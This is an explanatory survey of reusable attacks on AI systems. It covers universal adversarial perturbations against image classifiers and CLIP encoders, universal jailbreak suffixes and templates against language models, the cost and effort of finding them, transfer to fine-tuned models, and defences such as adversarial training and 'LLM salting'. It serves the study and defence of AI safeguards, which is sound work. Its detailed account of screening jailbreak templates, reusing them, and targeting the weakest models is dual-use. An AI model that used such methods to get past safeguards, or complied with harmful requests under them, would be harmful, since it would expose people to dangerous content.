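Image 1 gives v = (−3, 0). Image 2 needs the first component to be 6, so v becomes (6, 0). Image 3 changes v to (6, 8). These components add up to 14, four less than image 4 needs, and the smallest change that makes up the difference is to add 2 to each, giving (8, 10). This perturbation fools the classifier on images 2, 3 and 4. It no longer works on image 1, because no perturbation can both raise and lower the first value. If a fooling rate of 75 percent is enough, the algorithm stops here.

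The result depends on the order of the images. If image 1 had come last, the pass would have ended at (−3, 10), which works only on images 1 and 3. On real networks, the researchers shuffled the sample images and got a different perturbation each time. The perturbations for one network looked alike but pointed in nearly unrelated directions. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, no pair scored above 0.1. A network therefore has many universal perturbations, which matters when somebody tries to remove them.

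### Six networks in 2016

The researchers tested the algorithm on six image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. For each classifier, they computed a perturbation from 10,000 training images and added it to 50,000 validation images that the algorithm had not used. Under the maximum norm, the fooling rate ranged from 77.8 percent for VGG-19 to 93.7 percent for VGG-F. Under the Euclidean norm, it ranged from 82.0 to 90.3 percent.

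The fooling rates on the 10,000 sample images were almost the same as on the new validation images. The largest gap under the maximum norm was for GoogLeNet, at 80.8 percent on the sample and 78.9 percent on the validation images. The algorithm had therefore found something about the network, not just about the sample. With a sample of only 500 images, or one for every two categories, the perturbation for GoogLeNet still fooled more than 30 percent of the validation images.

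These networks are now about a decade old, so the rates do not describe current systems. The rates do show that the attacker can prepare the perturbation before seeing the target image, as precomputation requires.

### From one network to another

So far the attacker has had the network's weights and lacked only the picture. To measure transfer to other networks, the researchers tried each of their six perturbations on all six networks. The table gives the fooling rates in percent, with a row for each network used to compute a perturbation and a column for each network attacked.

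| Computed on | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | VGG-F | CaffeNet | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 78.3 | 73.1 | 63.4 | 55.8 | 63.4 | 56.5 |
| VGG-19 | 73.5 | 77.8 | 64.0 | 57.2 | 58.0 | 53.6 |
| VGG-F | 42.1 | 42.1 | 93.7 | 71.8 | 47.4 | 48.4 |
| CaffeNet | 39.9 | 39.9 | 74.0 | 93.3 | 48.0 | 47.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 47.0 | 45.5 | 46.3 | 46.3 | 84.0 | 50.5 |
| GoogLeNet | 39.2 | 39.8 | 46.2 | 43.8 | 45.5 | 78.9 |

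Each perturbation fooled the network it was computed for most often. VGG-19's perturbation fooled the other five networks on 53.6 to 73.5 percent of images, while GoogLeNet's fooled the other five on only 39.2 to 46.2 percent. The highest rates on other networks, all above 70 percent, were between networks of similar design (VGG-16 with VGG-19, and VGG-F with CaffeNet).

A perturbation's fooling rate on the network it was computed for is a poor predictor of its rate on other networks. VGG-F's perturbation has the highest rate on its own network and averages 50 percent on the others, while VGG-19's has the lowest rate on its own network but averages 61 percent on the others. Transfer between two networks also depends on which one the perturbation was computed for. VGG-16's perturbation fools VGG-F on 63.4 percent of images, but VGG-F's fools VGG-16 on only 42.1 percent. An attacker who doesn't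 know the target network would therefore do better to compute the perturbation on VGG-16 or VGG-19 than on the networks that are easiest to fool. However, the table covers a favourable case for transfer, because all six networks learned the same 1,000 categories.

Making a perturbation work on more pictures can make it transfer less well to other networks. Park and colleagues compared universal perturbations with ordinary ones on ten broad classes of ImageNet pictures. Each perturbation targeted a chosen label, and they counted only pictures on which it had already fooled the original network. The universal perturbations transferred much less often, both to a second network of the same design and to one of a different design.

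In another experiment, Park and colleagues added perturbations to training pictures, relabelled each picture with the perturbation's target, and trained new networks on the result. The perturbation was the only clue to the new label. With ordinary perturbations, each made for one picture, the best new network classified 74.5 percent of normal test pictures correctly. Accuracy fell to 34.3 percent when each perturbation had to work on 16 pictures, and to 23.2 percent with universal perturbations, where guessing would give 10 percent. The patterns in ordinary perturbations are therefore more useful for recognizing real objects than those in universal ones, and other networks are more likely to have learned them.

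The tradeoff depends partly on how the perturbation is computed. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) varies the network's weights and the sample images during the computation, and improves both the perturbation's fooling rate on new images and its transfer to other networks.

### Why one direction works for most images

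A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each label, separated by decision boundaries. The smallest perturbation that changes an image's label follows the shortest path to the nearest boundary and meets it at a right angle. If these paths pointed in unrelated directions for different images, no single perturbation could do much better than random noise.

Random noise is inefficient because most of it runs parallel to the decision boundary. It needs a Euclidean norm of about 20,000 to fool a classifier on a typical ImageNet picture, ten times the limit in the 2016 experiments. At that limit of 2,000, random noise fooled CaffeNet on 10 percent of images, while the universal perturbation fooled it on 85 percent. The shortest paths from different images to the boundary must therefore have something in common.

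The researchers computed the shortest path for many images, scaled the paths to equal length, and found a small set of directions that could be combined to rebuild most of them. A random mixture of the 100 most important directions fooled nearly 38 percent of new images, far more than ordinary noise did. The algorithm does better because it searches for a good direction within this set instead of taking one at random.

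Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) then asked, in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, whether these shared directions were enough to explain the effect. They first treated the boundary near each image as flat. They proved that if the shortest paths from the images to the boundary all lie within m dimensions, some direction fools most images at a size that grows with √m. Random noise needs a size that grows with √d, where d is the number of pixel values. For a simple weighted-sum classifier with 1,000 labels, m is 999, far less than d. But m is larger for deep networks, so the guarantee is too weak to account for perturbations as small as those found in 2016.

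The explanation also needs curvature. Suppose an image lies one unit from a boundary. If the boundary is flat, moving parallel to it never crosses it. If the boundary bends around the image in a circle of radius 5, the image is 4 units from the centre, and moving sideways in either direction crosses the circle after √(5² − 4²) = 3 units. So if the boundary bends around most images along the same direction, a modest step in that direction changes most labels, even if the shortest paths to the boundary have little in common.

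Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this on LeNet, a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. They used 100 images to find the directions along which the boundary curved most on average, and picked random perturbations from among them. These fooled nearly 85 percent of new images. The 2016 algorithm needed at least 2,000 images to do about as well. This is good evidence because the theory predicted these perturbations without anyone optimizing them to fool a network. However, curvature alone does not make a classifier easy to attack. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of the field, notes that vulnerability depends on the distance to the boundary, and that the link with curvature has been observed in neural networks but is not a general rule.

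When the researchers charted which label each category most often changed to on GoogLeNet, the categories fell into separate groups, and most members of a group changed to the same label. The algorithm does not favour particular labels. The researchers suggest that these dominant labels occupy large regions of image space, so a step in a suitable direction is likely to end in one of them, but they did not test this.

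### Features instead of blind spots

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) argue in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* that networks use the shared directions in the geometric account to classify ordinary pictures. On one network trained on CIFAR-10, they found a faint diamond-striped pattern that made the network classify almost any picture, including one of a deer, as a frog. A different pattern made the network stop recognizing frogs. Each class had directions like these, and its score rose or fell steadily with the amount of the pattern in the picture, almost regardless of what else the picture showed. If this is right, a designer cannot simply delete the vulnerable directions, and Jetley and colleagues found that suppressing them also reduces accuracy.

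In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020), Zhang, Benz and colleagues reached a similar view without using decision boundaries. They gave a network an image, a perturbation and the sum of the two, and recorded its scores for all 1,000 labels for each. If the scores for the sum resemble those for the perturbation alone, the perturbation determines the label. They first checked this by adding pairs of ordinary images together. In 445 of 1,000 pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two images, and in 96 percent of these it was the image whose scores were more similar to the sum's.

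When a universal perturbation aimed at the label "sea lion" was added to a picture, the network's scores for the sum followed the perturbation and had almost no correlation with its scores for the picture alone. To the network, the perturbation is in effect a picture of a sea lion, and the photograph under it is background noise. Universal perturbations without a target also dominated the picture, though less strongly. With ordinary perturbations, the picture dominated instead. These perturbations had little effect alone and worked only in combination with the picture they were made for.

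An attacker therefore does not need the network's training images for the precomputation, since almost any images can supply the noise. Zhang and colleagues made targeted perturbations from unrelated images, and these worked about as well as earlier ones made from the original training data. The attacker still needed the network's weights.

Both accounts are compatible with curved boundaries. Jetley and colleagues found their class patterns by looking for the most curved directions, and the boundary may look curved where a network responds strongly to one pattern. Other proposals concern the kind of pattern. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) attributes the strength of such small changes to networks' high sensitivity to fine detail.

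### Retraining on known perturbations

An obvious defence is to train the network on images with universal perturbations added. The 2016 researchers tried this on VGG-F. They computed ten perturbations, added one at random to about half the training images, and trained the network for five more rounds. A new perturbation computed for the retrained network fooled 76.2 percent of validation images, down from 93.7 percent before retraining. Repeating the procedure with ten more perturbations raised the rate to 80.0 percent, and further repetitions did not bring it below 76.2 percent.

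This happens because many different perturbations exist. Training against ten of them leaves the others, and the algorithm finds one. The defender has done the equivalent of replacing one prime with another of about the same length. The attacker has to repeat the precomputation, but the result is almost as effective as before. The 76.2 percent figure applies to an attacker who has the new weights and repeats the precomputation. It does not measure how well the ten old perturbations still work, and they may have become much weaker.

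### Image encoders that many products share

Much recent work concerns CLIP, a family of models trained on pictures and their captions. Each model has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into lists of numbers so that a picture and a fitting description get similar lists. The model can classify pictures into categories it was never trained on by comparing each picture's list with those of the category names. Developers also use the image encoder to process pictures for chatbots. Such chatbots can inherit weaknesses from the encoders they are built on, according to *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026).

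Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, computed a single perturbation on up to 64 public CLIP encoders and tested it on nine others. Each step used only a few encoders, mainly those that the current perturbation fooled least. The perturbation could change each pixel value by at most 12 out of 255. They measured success as the share of its normal performance that a model loses, so a fall in accuracy from 60 percent to 22 percent would count as about 63 percent. This measure differs from the fooling rate used in 2016, so the two sets of figures cannot be compared directly.

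The success rate averaged 75.6 percent over the nine encoders and eight sets of pictures, and was 63.4 percent on ImageNet alone. The best earlier perturbation in the comparison averaged 51.6 percent. Much of the difference came from the number of encoders used to compute the perturbation. The average was 48.4 percent with one encoder, 69.2 percent with 16 and 73.6 percent with 32. The choice of sample pictures mattered less, as the average for 16 encoders fell by only four points when Huang and colleagues replaced ImageNet with a different collection.

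The computation was modest. With a pool of 16 encoders, it took 0.3 days on one graphics processor when each step used a single encoder, and 8 days when each step used all of them. The researchers also published a collection of finished perturbations, which anyone can load and apply in a few lines of code. As with a downloaded rainbow table, the user does none of the precomputation.

The same perturbation also affected four chatbots that combine an image encoder with a language model, although it was not designed to. On a standard captioning test, BLIP2 lost 64.1 percent of its score, OpenFlamingo 53.3 percent, LLaVA 29.6 percent and MiniGPT-4 28.6 percent. On one question-answering test, MiniGPT-4 lost 4 percent. LLaVA uses the same type of OpenAI encoder as OpenFlamingo, and MiniGPT-4 the same type as BLIP2, so sharing an encoder type does not produce equal damage. The rest of the system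 also affects the result.

An attacker can also choose the output a perturbation causes. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) computed a perturbation on a single public CLIP model. The perturbation made ordinary ImageNet classifiers give the attacker's chosen label on up to 85 percent of pictures. The attacker needed public pictures and the category names, but not the classifiers' weights or any queries to them. Xu and colleagues also report best-case success rates of 84 percent on commercial image search and 80 percent on GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 models.

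Three papers from 2026 extend these attacks. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* adds a universal change to text by putting the same replacement word into every caption. *LAMP* attacks models that compare several pictures at once, and succeeded about 70 percent of the time against each of two defences. In *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, a perturbation made with GoogLeNet alone cut that network's accuracy by 29.2 percent, but cut ResNet-50's by 45.2 percent. In the 2016 table, no perturbation did better on a network other than the one it was made for.

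### Robustly trained networks

Retraining on ten fixed perturbations did little, but adversarial training works better. The developer computes fresh perturbations against the current network throughout training, so the network does not just learn to ignore a short list. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) found this "surprisingly effective" against universal perturbations, though it reduced accuracy on normal pictures. The paper's own version, which trains against perturbations shared by several images, kept more of that accuracy for the same protection.

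Huang and colleagues tested their attack on two CLIP encoders that other researchers had trained adversarially. It succeeded on average 13.4 percent of the time against one and 6.6 percent against the other, compared with 75.6 percent against ordinary encoders. The two encoders largely withstood pixel changes of up to 12 out of 255, although they had been trained only against changes of up to 2. Adversarial training is more like using a longer prime than a private one, because it makes the precomputed result less effective instead of only forcing the attacker to compute a new one.

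The protection depended on how the attacker was allowed to change the picture. When Huang and colleagues limited the Euclidean norm instead of the change to each pixel, the success rates rose to 58.3 and 27.0 percent. When they covered part of the picture with a universal patch, which could change the pixels under it by any amount, the rates were 96.2 and 95.8 percent. A patch is easier for a person to notice, but nobody may be looking at the pictures that an automated system processes.

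## Shared jailbreak prompts

A universal jailbreak works on many requests, much as a universal perturbation works on many images. Attackers can share such a jailbreak in three forms, each of which leaves the next user a different amount of work.

- A **fixed string** stays the same, character for character, and the user adds it to any request.
- A **template** is a longer text with a slot for the request. Only the contents of the slot change.
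- A **mechanism** is a general idea for getting past safeguards. The user still has to turn it into a new prompt and test whether it works.

An attacker can reuse a jailbreak string or template, like a stored hash collision, just by sending it in a query. Knowing the mechanism behind a jailbreak only shortens the search for a new prompt.

### How often a universal jailbreak has to work

The nonprofit FAR.AI tested the safeguards of leading models in July 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on at least 75 percent of the harmful requests in at least one domain, such as explosives or cyberattacks. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), compares such a jailbreak to a "reusable key".

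The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, defines a universal jailbreak by what it lets users do. Xander Davies, who leads the AISI red team that attacks models to find their weaknesses, says in *State of Jailbreaks* that a universal jailbreak lets users carry out harmful processes that take many exchanges with the model.

A jailbreak can meet FAR.AI's definition without meeting this one. Suppose a process needs eight answers and the jailbreak has an independent 75 percent chance of working on each request. The chance of getting all eight on the first attempt is 0.75⁸, or 10 percent. With two attempts at each answer, it rises to 60 percent, but only if failures are random. Retrying doesn't help if the model always refuses one of the eight requests.

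### One suffix for many requests

The best-known fixed strings are suffixes, which an attacker adds to the end of a request. Zou, Wang and colleagues used an automatic search to find them in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). The suffixes look like gibberish. The search needs a model's weights, so the researchers ran it on open models, then tried the suffixes on commercial models whose weights they did not have.

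One suffix worked on about 47 percent of the test requests on GPT-3.5. When the researchers tried several suffixes and counted a request as broken if any worked, the figure rose to about 87 percent. Using several suffixes can therefore raise coverage, as using several rainbow tables does. On Claude 2, the whole set worked on only about 2 percent of requests.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested transfer more widely in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, computing suffixes and trying them on 13 open models. They found that transfer between models was poor and inconsistent, but most suffixes that worked on a model also worked on new kinds of harmful request to that model. A suffix can therefore be reusable across requests without being reusable across models.

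Even on a single model, some suffixes are far more reusable than others. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) computed 1,200 suffixes, each for a single harmful request, on Gemma 2, a small open model from Google. They then tried every suffix on 741 requests, which gave almost 900,000 prompts. A second model graded each answer from 0 to 1 by how harmful and useful it was, and the researchers counted grades of 0.65 or higher as successes.

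Most of the suffixes worked on more than 2 percent of the requests, or at least 15 of the 741, though the search had targeted only one request. The strongest worked on 20 to 60 percent. Whether these suffixes count as universal depends on the threshold. At 2 percent most of them do, at 20 percent only the strongest do, and at 75 percent none do.

An attacker can use this unevenness by computing many suffixes, testing them in advance and keeping the best. This adds to the one-time work but not to the work per target. Ben-Tov and colleagues also found that the more universal suffixes had a stronger influence on the model's internal state just before it began to answer, which reduced the influence of the request.

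### Prompts that circulate online

Many jailbreaks are readable text that people write by hand and share. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *"Do Anything Now"*, collected 1,405 such prompts posted on forums, chat servers and websites between December 2022 and December 2023. Five of them succeeded about 95 percent of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days. Anyone who copied one could use it without having to write a jailbreak themselves.

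The developer can also see a public prompt and train the model or its filters to recognize it. Timm and colleagues therefore expected exact copies to work less well. They took only the underlying mechanisms and wrote their own versions, which did not depend on any particular request.

Some developers, however, leave public prompts unpatched. FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* (May 2026) that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The new weights did not stop the old attack, whereas a new prime makes a stored database of logarithms useless. In the same tests, attacks that took little skill succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time in every domain.

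### 1,500 combinations on four models

In tests from July 2026, FAR.AI measured how common reusable jailbreaks are on commercial models. Timm and colleagues assembled 67 building blocks from research papers, code repositories and online communities, and added a few of their own. Twenty-three of the blocks can each carry a harmful request, and the others modify the prompt or follow it up. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. Each combination is a template in which only the request changes.

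The researchers tested 1,000 combinations drawn at random and 500 chosen by one experienced red-teamer. They ran all 1,500 on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. They did not tailor the combinations to any of these models.

The test requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Each domain had 72 requests. Half asked for specific technical information with little legitimate use, and half were less technical but plainly harmful. There were too many combinations to run each one on every request, so the researchers tested in three stages, separately for each model and domain.

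1. They tried each combination on eight requests and kept it if at least four succeeded.
2. They tried the remaining combinations on 24 other requests and again required a success rate of at least 50 percent.
3. They ran the survivors on all 72 requests. A combination that succeeded on at least 54 counted as universal for that model and domain.

The first stage discards few good candidates. A combination that works on 75 percent of requests has a 97 percent chance of passing, compared with 11 percent for one that works on 25 percent.

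| Model | Universal among 1,000 random combinations | Universal among 500 expert-guided combinations | Average spending per universal jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found; estimated at over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found; estimated at over $14,200 |

The expert-guided set was half as large, so the counts understate how much the red-teamer's choices helped. On Grok 4.5, 77 percent of the expert-guided combinations were universal, compared with 6.3 percent of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46 percent and 1.8 percent. The two sets' success rates were closely correlated across models and domains, so the red-teamer was apparently exploiting the same weaknesses as the random search, but more efficiently.

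The same combinations often worked on both weaker models. There were only 500 expert-guided combinations, and 385 and 231 add up to 616, so at least 116 must have been universal on both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though not necessarily in the same domain. None was universal on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Templates can therefore transfer between companies' models, but a set that works on some models may fail on others.

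The count also depends on how many domains the definition requires. Most of the random jailbreaks were universal in only one domain, while many more of the expert-guided ones were universal in three or more. None was universal in biology on Grok 4.5, so that model's count of 385 would have been zero if FAR.AI had required success in all five domains.

Timm and colleagues also tested some earlier models and found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 either. Ten expert-guided combinations were universal in biology on Grok 4.3, but none of those ten were universal on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

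### How far to trust the counts

With more than 240,000 answers to judge, the researchers used a language model to score them. It rated each answer on whether it complied, whether it was relevant, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained, and an answer had to pass all three tests to count as a success. To check the scoring, people on FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 answers by hand and reviewed those where their labels differed from the model's. The labels matched for 89 percent of the answers. The model wrongly counted 2.3 percent of the failures as successes, but missed 23.6 percent of the real successes.

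These misses make the 75 percent threshold stricter than it looks. If the misses were random, a jailbreak that always worked would score only about 76 percent. In biology, where the scoring missed a third of the successes, the same jailbreak would score about 67 percent and fall below the threshold. The misses cannot be entirely random, since ten combinations did pass in biology on Grok 4.3. But the true number of universal jailbreaks is probably higher than the number counted, and the lack of any in biology on Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence of good safeguards than it seems.

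Scoring errors are a less likely explanation for the zeros on the Anthropic and OpenAI models. The hand-labelled sample included 100 answers each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and after review, the human labellers had found no successful jailbreaks among them. The sample did not include the newer models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Neither the automated scoring nor the red-teamers checked whether the answers were correct. Earlier research found that jailbroken models give worse answers, but Timm and colleagues cite newer work in which this effect disappears as models become more capable. Some of the technical requests in chemistry and explosives were ambiguous, and the outside experts who reviewed them disagreed about how harmful they were, but the models refused almost all of them without a jailbreak.

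A larger limitation is that all the combinations were fixed in advance. The researchers left out attacks that repeatedly adjust a prompt in response to the target's answers, because running them on so many requests would have cost too much. They note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. The zeros therefore show that a stock of ready-made templates failed, which matters to an attacker who wants to reuse old work, but not that a new search against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would fail.

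The timing of FAR.AI's test, in the week of July 13, 2026, may also have helped Fable 5. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, the US government had restricted the model on June 12 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, and Anthropic restored it on July 1 after fixing the problem.

Google and OpenAI have since released newer models. For these, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security startup Gray Swan, instead reports the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards. For chemical weapons, this is 5.7 percent on Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 percent on GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures cannot be converted into a number of universal jailbreaks, because a rate of 5.7 percent could come from a few prompts that work on almost every request or from many that each work on one or two.

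### What the $58 pays for

FAR.AI's averages of $58 and $278 are what it spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. They imply that it spent about $3,650 in total on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. In its announcement, FAR.AI wrote that $58 was enough for an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked "across every domain we tested". The technical report does not support this, because $58 is the average for a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and none was universal in biology.

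An attacker may need only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also modelled someone who tests candidates one at a time and stops at the first that proves universal. This attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and discards it if fewer than half succeed. Candidates that pass go through a longer test with 103 requests in total, enough to tell a jailbreak that works 85 percent of the time from one that works 75 percent of the time with reasonable confidence. The expected cost is

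price per query × queries per candidate × candidates tried × redundancy.

Suppose a query costs two cents and a tenth of candidates pass the short test. Each candidate then takes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 queries on average, or 35 cents. If one candidate in 50 passes both tests, the attacker spends an average of $17.50 to find one.

The redundancy factor is 1 if the successful jailbreaks are all different and grows as they become more alike. A factor of 3 would raise the estimate in this example to $52.50. The reasoning is that ten versions of one trick reveal fewer weaknesses than ten separate tricks. But an attacker who draws at random from the same pool needs the same number of draws on average either way, so this factor may overstate the cost.

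In the four domains with successes, the modelled cost for a single attacker was $102 to $206 on Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Skipping the short test would make the search about five to eleven times as expensive. Grok 4.5 is easier to break than Gemini 3.1 Pro under both ways of estimating cost, but the ranking of domains depends on the method. On Grok 4.5, cyber is the cheapest domain when total spending is divided by successes, at $24, but the most expensive of the four in the single-attacker model, at $206.

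The modelled cost of finding a universal jailbreak falls as the success threshold rises, even though a stricter threshold should make one harder to find. By the researchers' formula, confirming a jailbreak takes 142 requests at a threshold of 60 percent but only 25 at 90 percent, and this saving outweighs the smaller number of candidates that pass. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how much testing an attacker does before trusting a jailbreak, and an attacker who accepted one that seemed to work could spend less.

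Where nobody found a universal jailbreak, the researchers calculated a lower bound on the cost of finding one. If n random candidates all fail, then with 95 percent confidence fewer than about 3/n of all candidates work, so an attacker should expect to try at least n/3 before finding one. The resulting bound was $14,200 for every domain on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and for biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It depends mainly on how long FAR.AI searched. A longer search without success would have raised it, so it can't be used to tell which of these safeguards is strongest.

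After 1,000 failures, the bound still allows up to 0.3 percent of combinations to be universal jailbreaks. If the random draws were representative, that would be up to 300,000 out of 100 million.

All these estimates cover only the charges for querying the target model. They assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and leave out the labour of building it and the experience that made the expert-guided set so effective. Timm and colleagues therefore recommend using the dollar figures to compare models, not to estimate what an attacker without the toolkit would pay.

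### Hours of expert work

Finding a jailbreak for a well-defended model may mainly take skilled people's time. The AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its red team needs to find a universal jailbreak. According to Davies, the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours between models released six months apart. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives this difference as roughly 40-fold. AISI still found some way around the safeguards of every system it tested, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

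The time an attack takes also depends on the subject of the request. Davies gives 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The AI Security Institute found that stronger safeguards made attacks take longer only for certain kinds of malicious request. A single figure for a whole model can therefore be misleading, as FAR.AI's results for biology also suggest.

In May 2026 the same team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The article does not say whether the jailbreak was universal. The team attacked another system, which the article does not name, with an algorithm that sent thousands of automated prompts until the model's safeguards failed. Working hours do not measure the full effort behind such an attack, because computers do much of the work.

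Many more people took part in public tests of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which filter a model's inputs and outputs. In the original tests, reported in 2025, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to find one jailbreak that would make a guarded model answer ten forbidden questions. None succeeded. The company then opened a demonstration with eight questions to the public for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four got through all eight questions, and Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak.

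These thousands of hours are not comparable with AISI's seven, because AISI reports how long one skilled team took to succeed, while Anthropic's totals include the hours of everyone who failed. The 339 participants in the public demonstration spent about 11 hours each on average, so the person who found the universal jailbreak may have needed a small part of the 3,700 hours. But anyone who wanted to be confident of finding one would have had to recruit many people or know in advance who would succeed.

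In another 1,700 hours of attacks on the later filters in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, no participant got answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. This standard is stricter than FAR.AI's, which a jailbreak can meet by succeeding on three quarters of the requests in only one of five domains.

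## What the attacked models have in common

Two of the four conditions for reusing an attack with little extra work concern the parameter that the targets share. The attacker has to know it in advance, and it has to stay fixed long enough for the reuse to justify the precomputation. Servers either use the same prime or don't, but models can have more or less in common. A jailbreak computed on one set of weights may work reliably on a copy, half the time on a fine-tuned version and only occasionally on another company's model.

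### One model, many customers

The closest counterpart to a shared prime is a hosted model, where many companies' products send requests to the same weights. This case led Vörös to compare jailbreaks with rainbow tables. The products still differ in their system prompts, the instructions a developer places before every conversation, and these can affect how easily a jailbreak works. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) therefore treats 100 versions of one small Google model that differ only in their system prompts as separate systems.

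### Models built on the same base

Many companies download a public model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. The company may keep the new weights secret, but an attacker can still study the public base model. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested how much that helps the attacker. They fine-tuned each of eight public chat models on five datasets covering general instructions, programming and mathematics. Their attacker had the base model's weights but could not query the fine-tuned models.

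The table gives the percentage of 100 harmful requests for which an attack worked, averaged over the five fine-tuned versions of each base model. The results in the first three columns come from the suffix search of Zou and colleagues, and those in the last come from a method that Tan and colleagues designed for transfer.

| Base model | Search on the fine-tuned model itself | Search on its base | Search on several models, base unknown | Search designed for transfer |
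|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 47.4 | 24.4 | 40.2 | 69.6 |
| Llama-2 13B | 29.6 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 62.6 |
| Llama-3 8B | 34.8 | 12.4 | 1.4 | 75.8 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 43.8 | 17.2 | 19.0 | 89.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 48.4 | 17.8 | 9.0 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.0 | 30.0 | 2.8 | 86.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 65.0 | 24.4 | 9.8 | 67.2 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 70.2 | 39.6 | 21.8 | 85.6 |

The average success rate falls from 50 percent in the first column to 22 percent in the second, where the attacker has only the base model. It falls to 13 percent when the attacker doesn't know the base model, although attacks on Llama-2 7B and DeepSeek 7B succeeded more often in that case.

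For the last column, the attacker first fine-tunes the base model on several unrelated tasks and checks which prompts still work. The search then favors prompts that affect the base model's internal state in the same way as the ones that still worked. The average rises to 76 percent, higher than in the first column, because the search method is better. This doesn't mean that the base model is more useful to an attacker than the target's own weights.

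Each of these prompts was for a single request, so the attacker can reuse it on many products but has to search again for the next request. A universal jailbreak for one model can instead be reused for many requests to that model. The attacker can also search for a single-request prompt before the product exists, which makes the search precomputation in the strict sense. Tan and colleagues call such a weakness "long-lived" for this reason, though they tested it only on models they had fine-tuned themselves and did not follow any product over time.

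### Salting a model

A company could try to fine-tune its copy so that old attacks stop working. Vörös did this by changing how a model represents refusal.

As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) explains how to find a "refusal direction" in them, following work by Arditi and colleagues in 2024. The direction is the average of the activations for a set of harmful prompts minus the average for a set of harmless ones. Adding it to the activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse fewer harmful ones. Vörös found that ordinary fine-tuning hardly moved a model's activations relative to this direction, which may be why so many attacks still work afterwards.

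The experiment used two open seven-billion-parameter chat models, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B. The training data was 90 percent ordinary helpful conversation and 10 percent harmful requests. One part of the training objective rewarded the usual answers, including refusals. The other penalized activations along the old refusal direction when the model processed a harmful request. Vörös applied this penalty only to layers 16 to 20, where the direction was most visible, and called the procedure "LLM salting".

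Vörös then tried 300 suffix attacks per model, all of which had worked on the original version. On LLaMA-2, roughly 40 to 60 percent still worked after ordinary fine-tuning or a change of system prompt. After salting, only 2.75 percent worked on LLaMA-2 and 1.35 percent on Vicuna. These figures are presumably averages, since neither gives a whole number out of 300. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, stayed about the same. The ordinary fine-tuning used the same data as salting, so the extra protection must come from the penalty and not from practice at refusing harmful requests.

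The experiment is a good test of whether old attacks still work, and stopping those is all a password salt is meant to do. But Vörös reports no search for new attacks on the salted models, so the work needed to break one from scratch is unknown. It could be small, since retraining an image classifier on known universal perturbations did little to stop newly computed ones.

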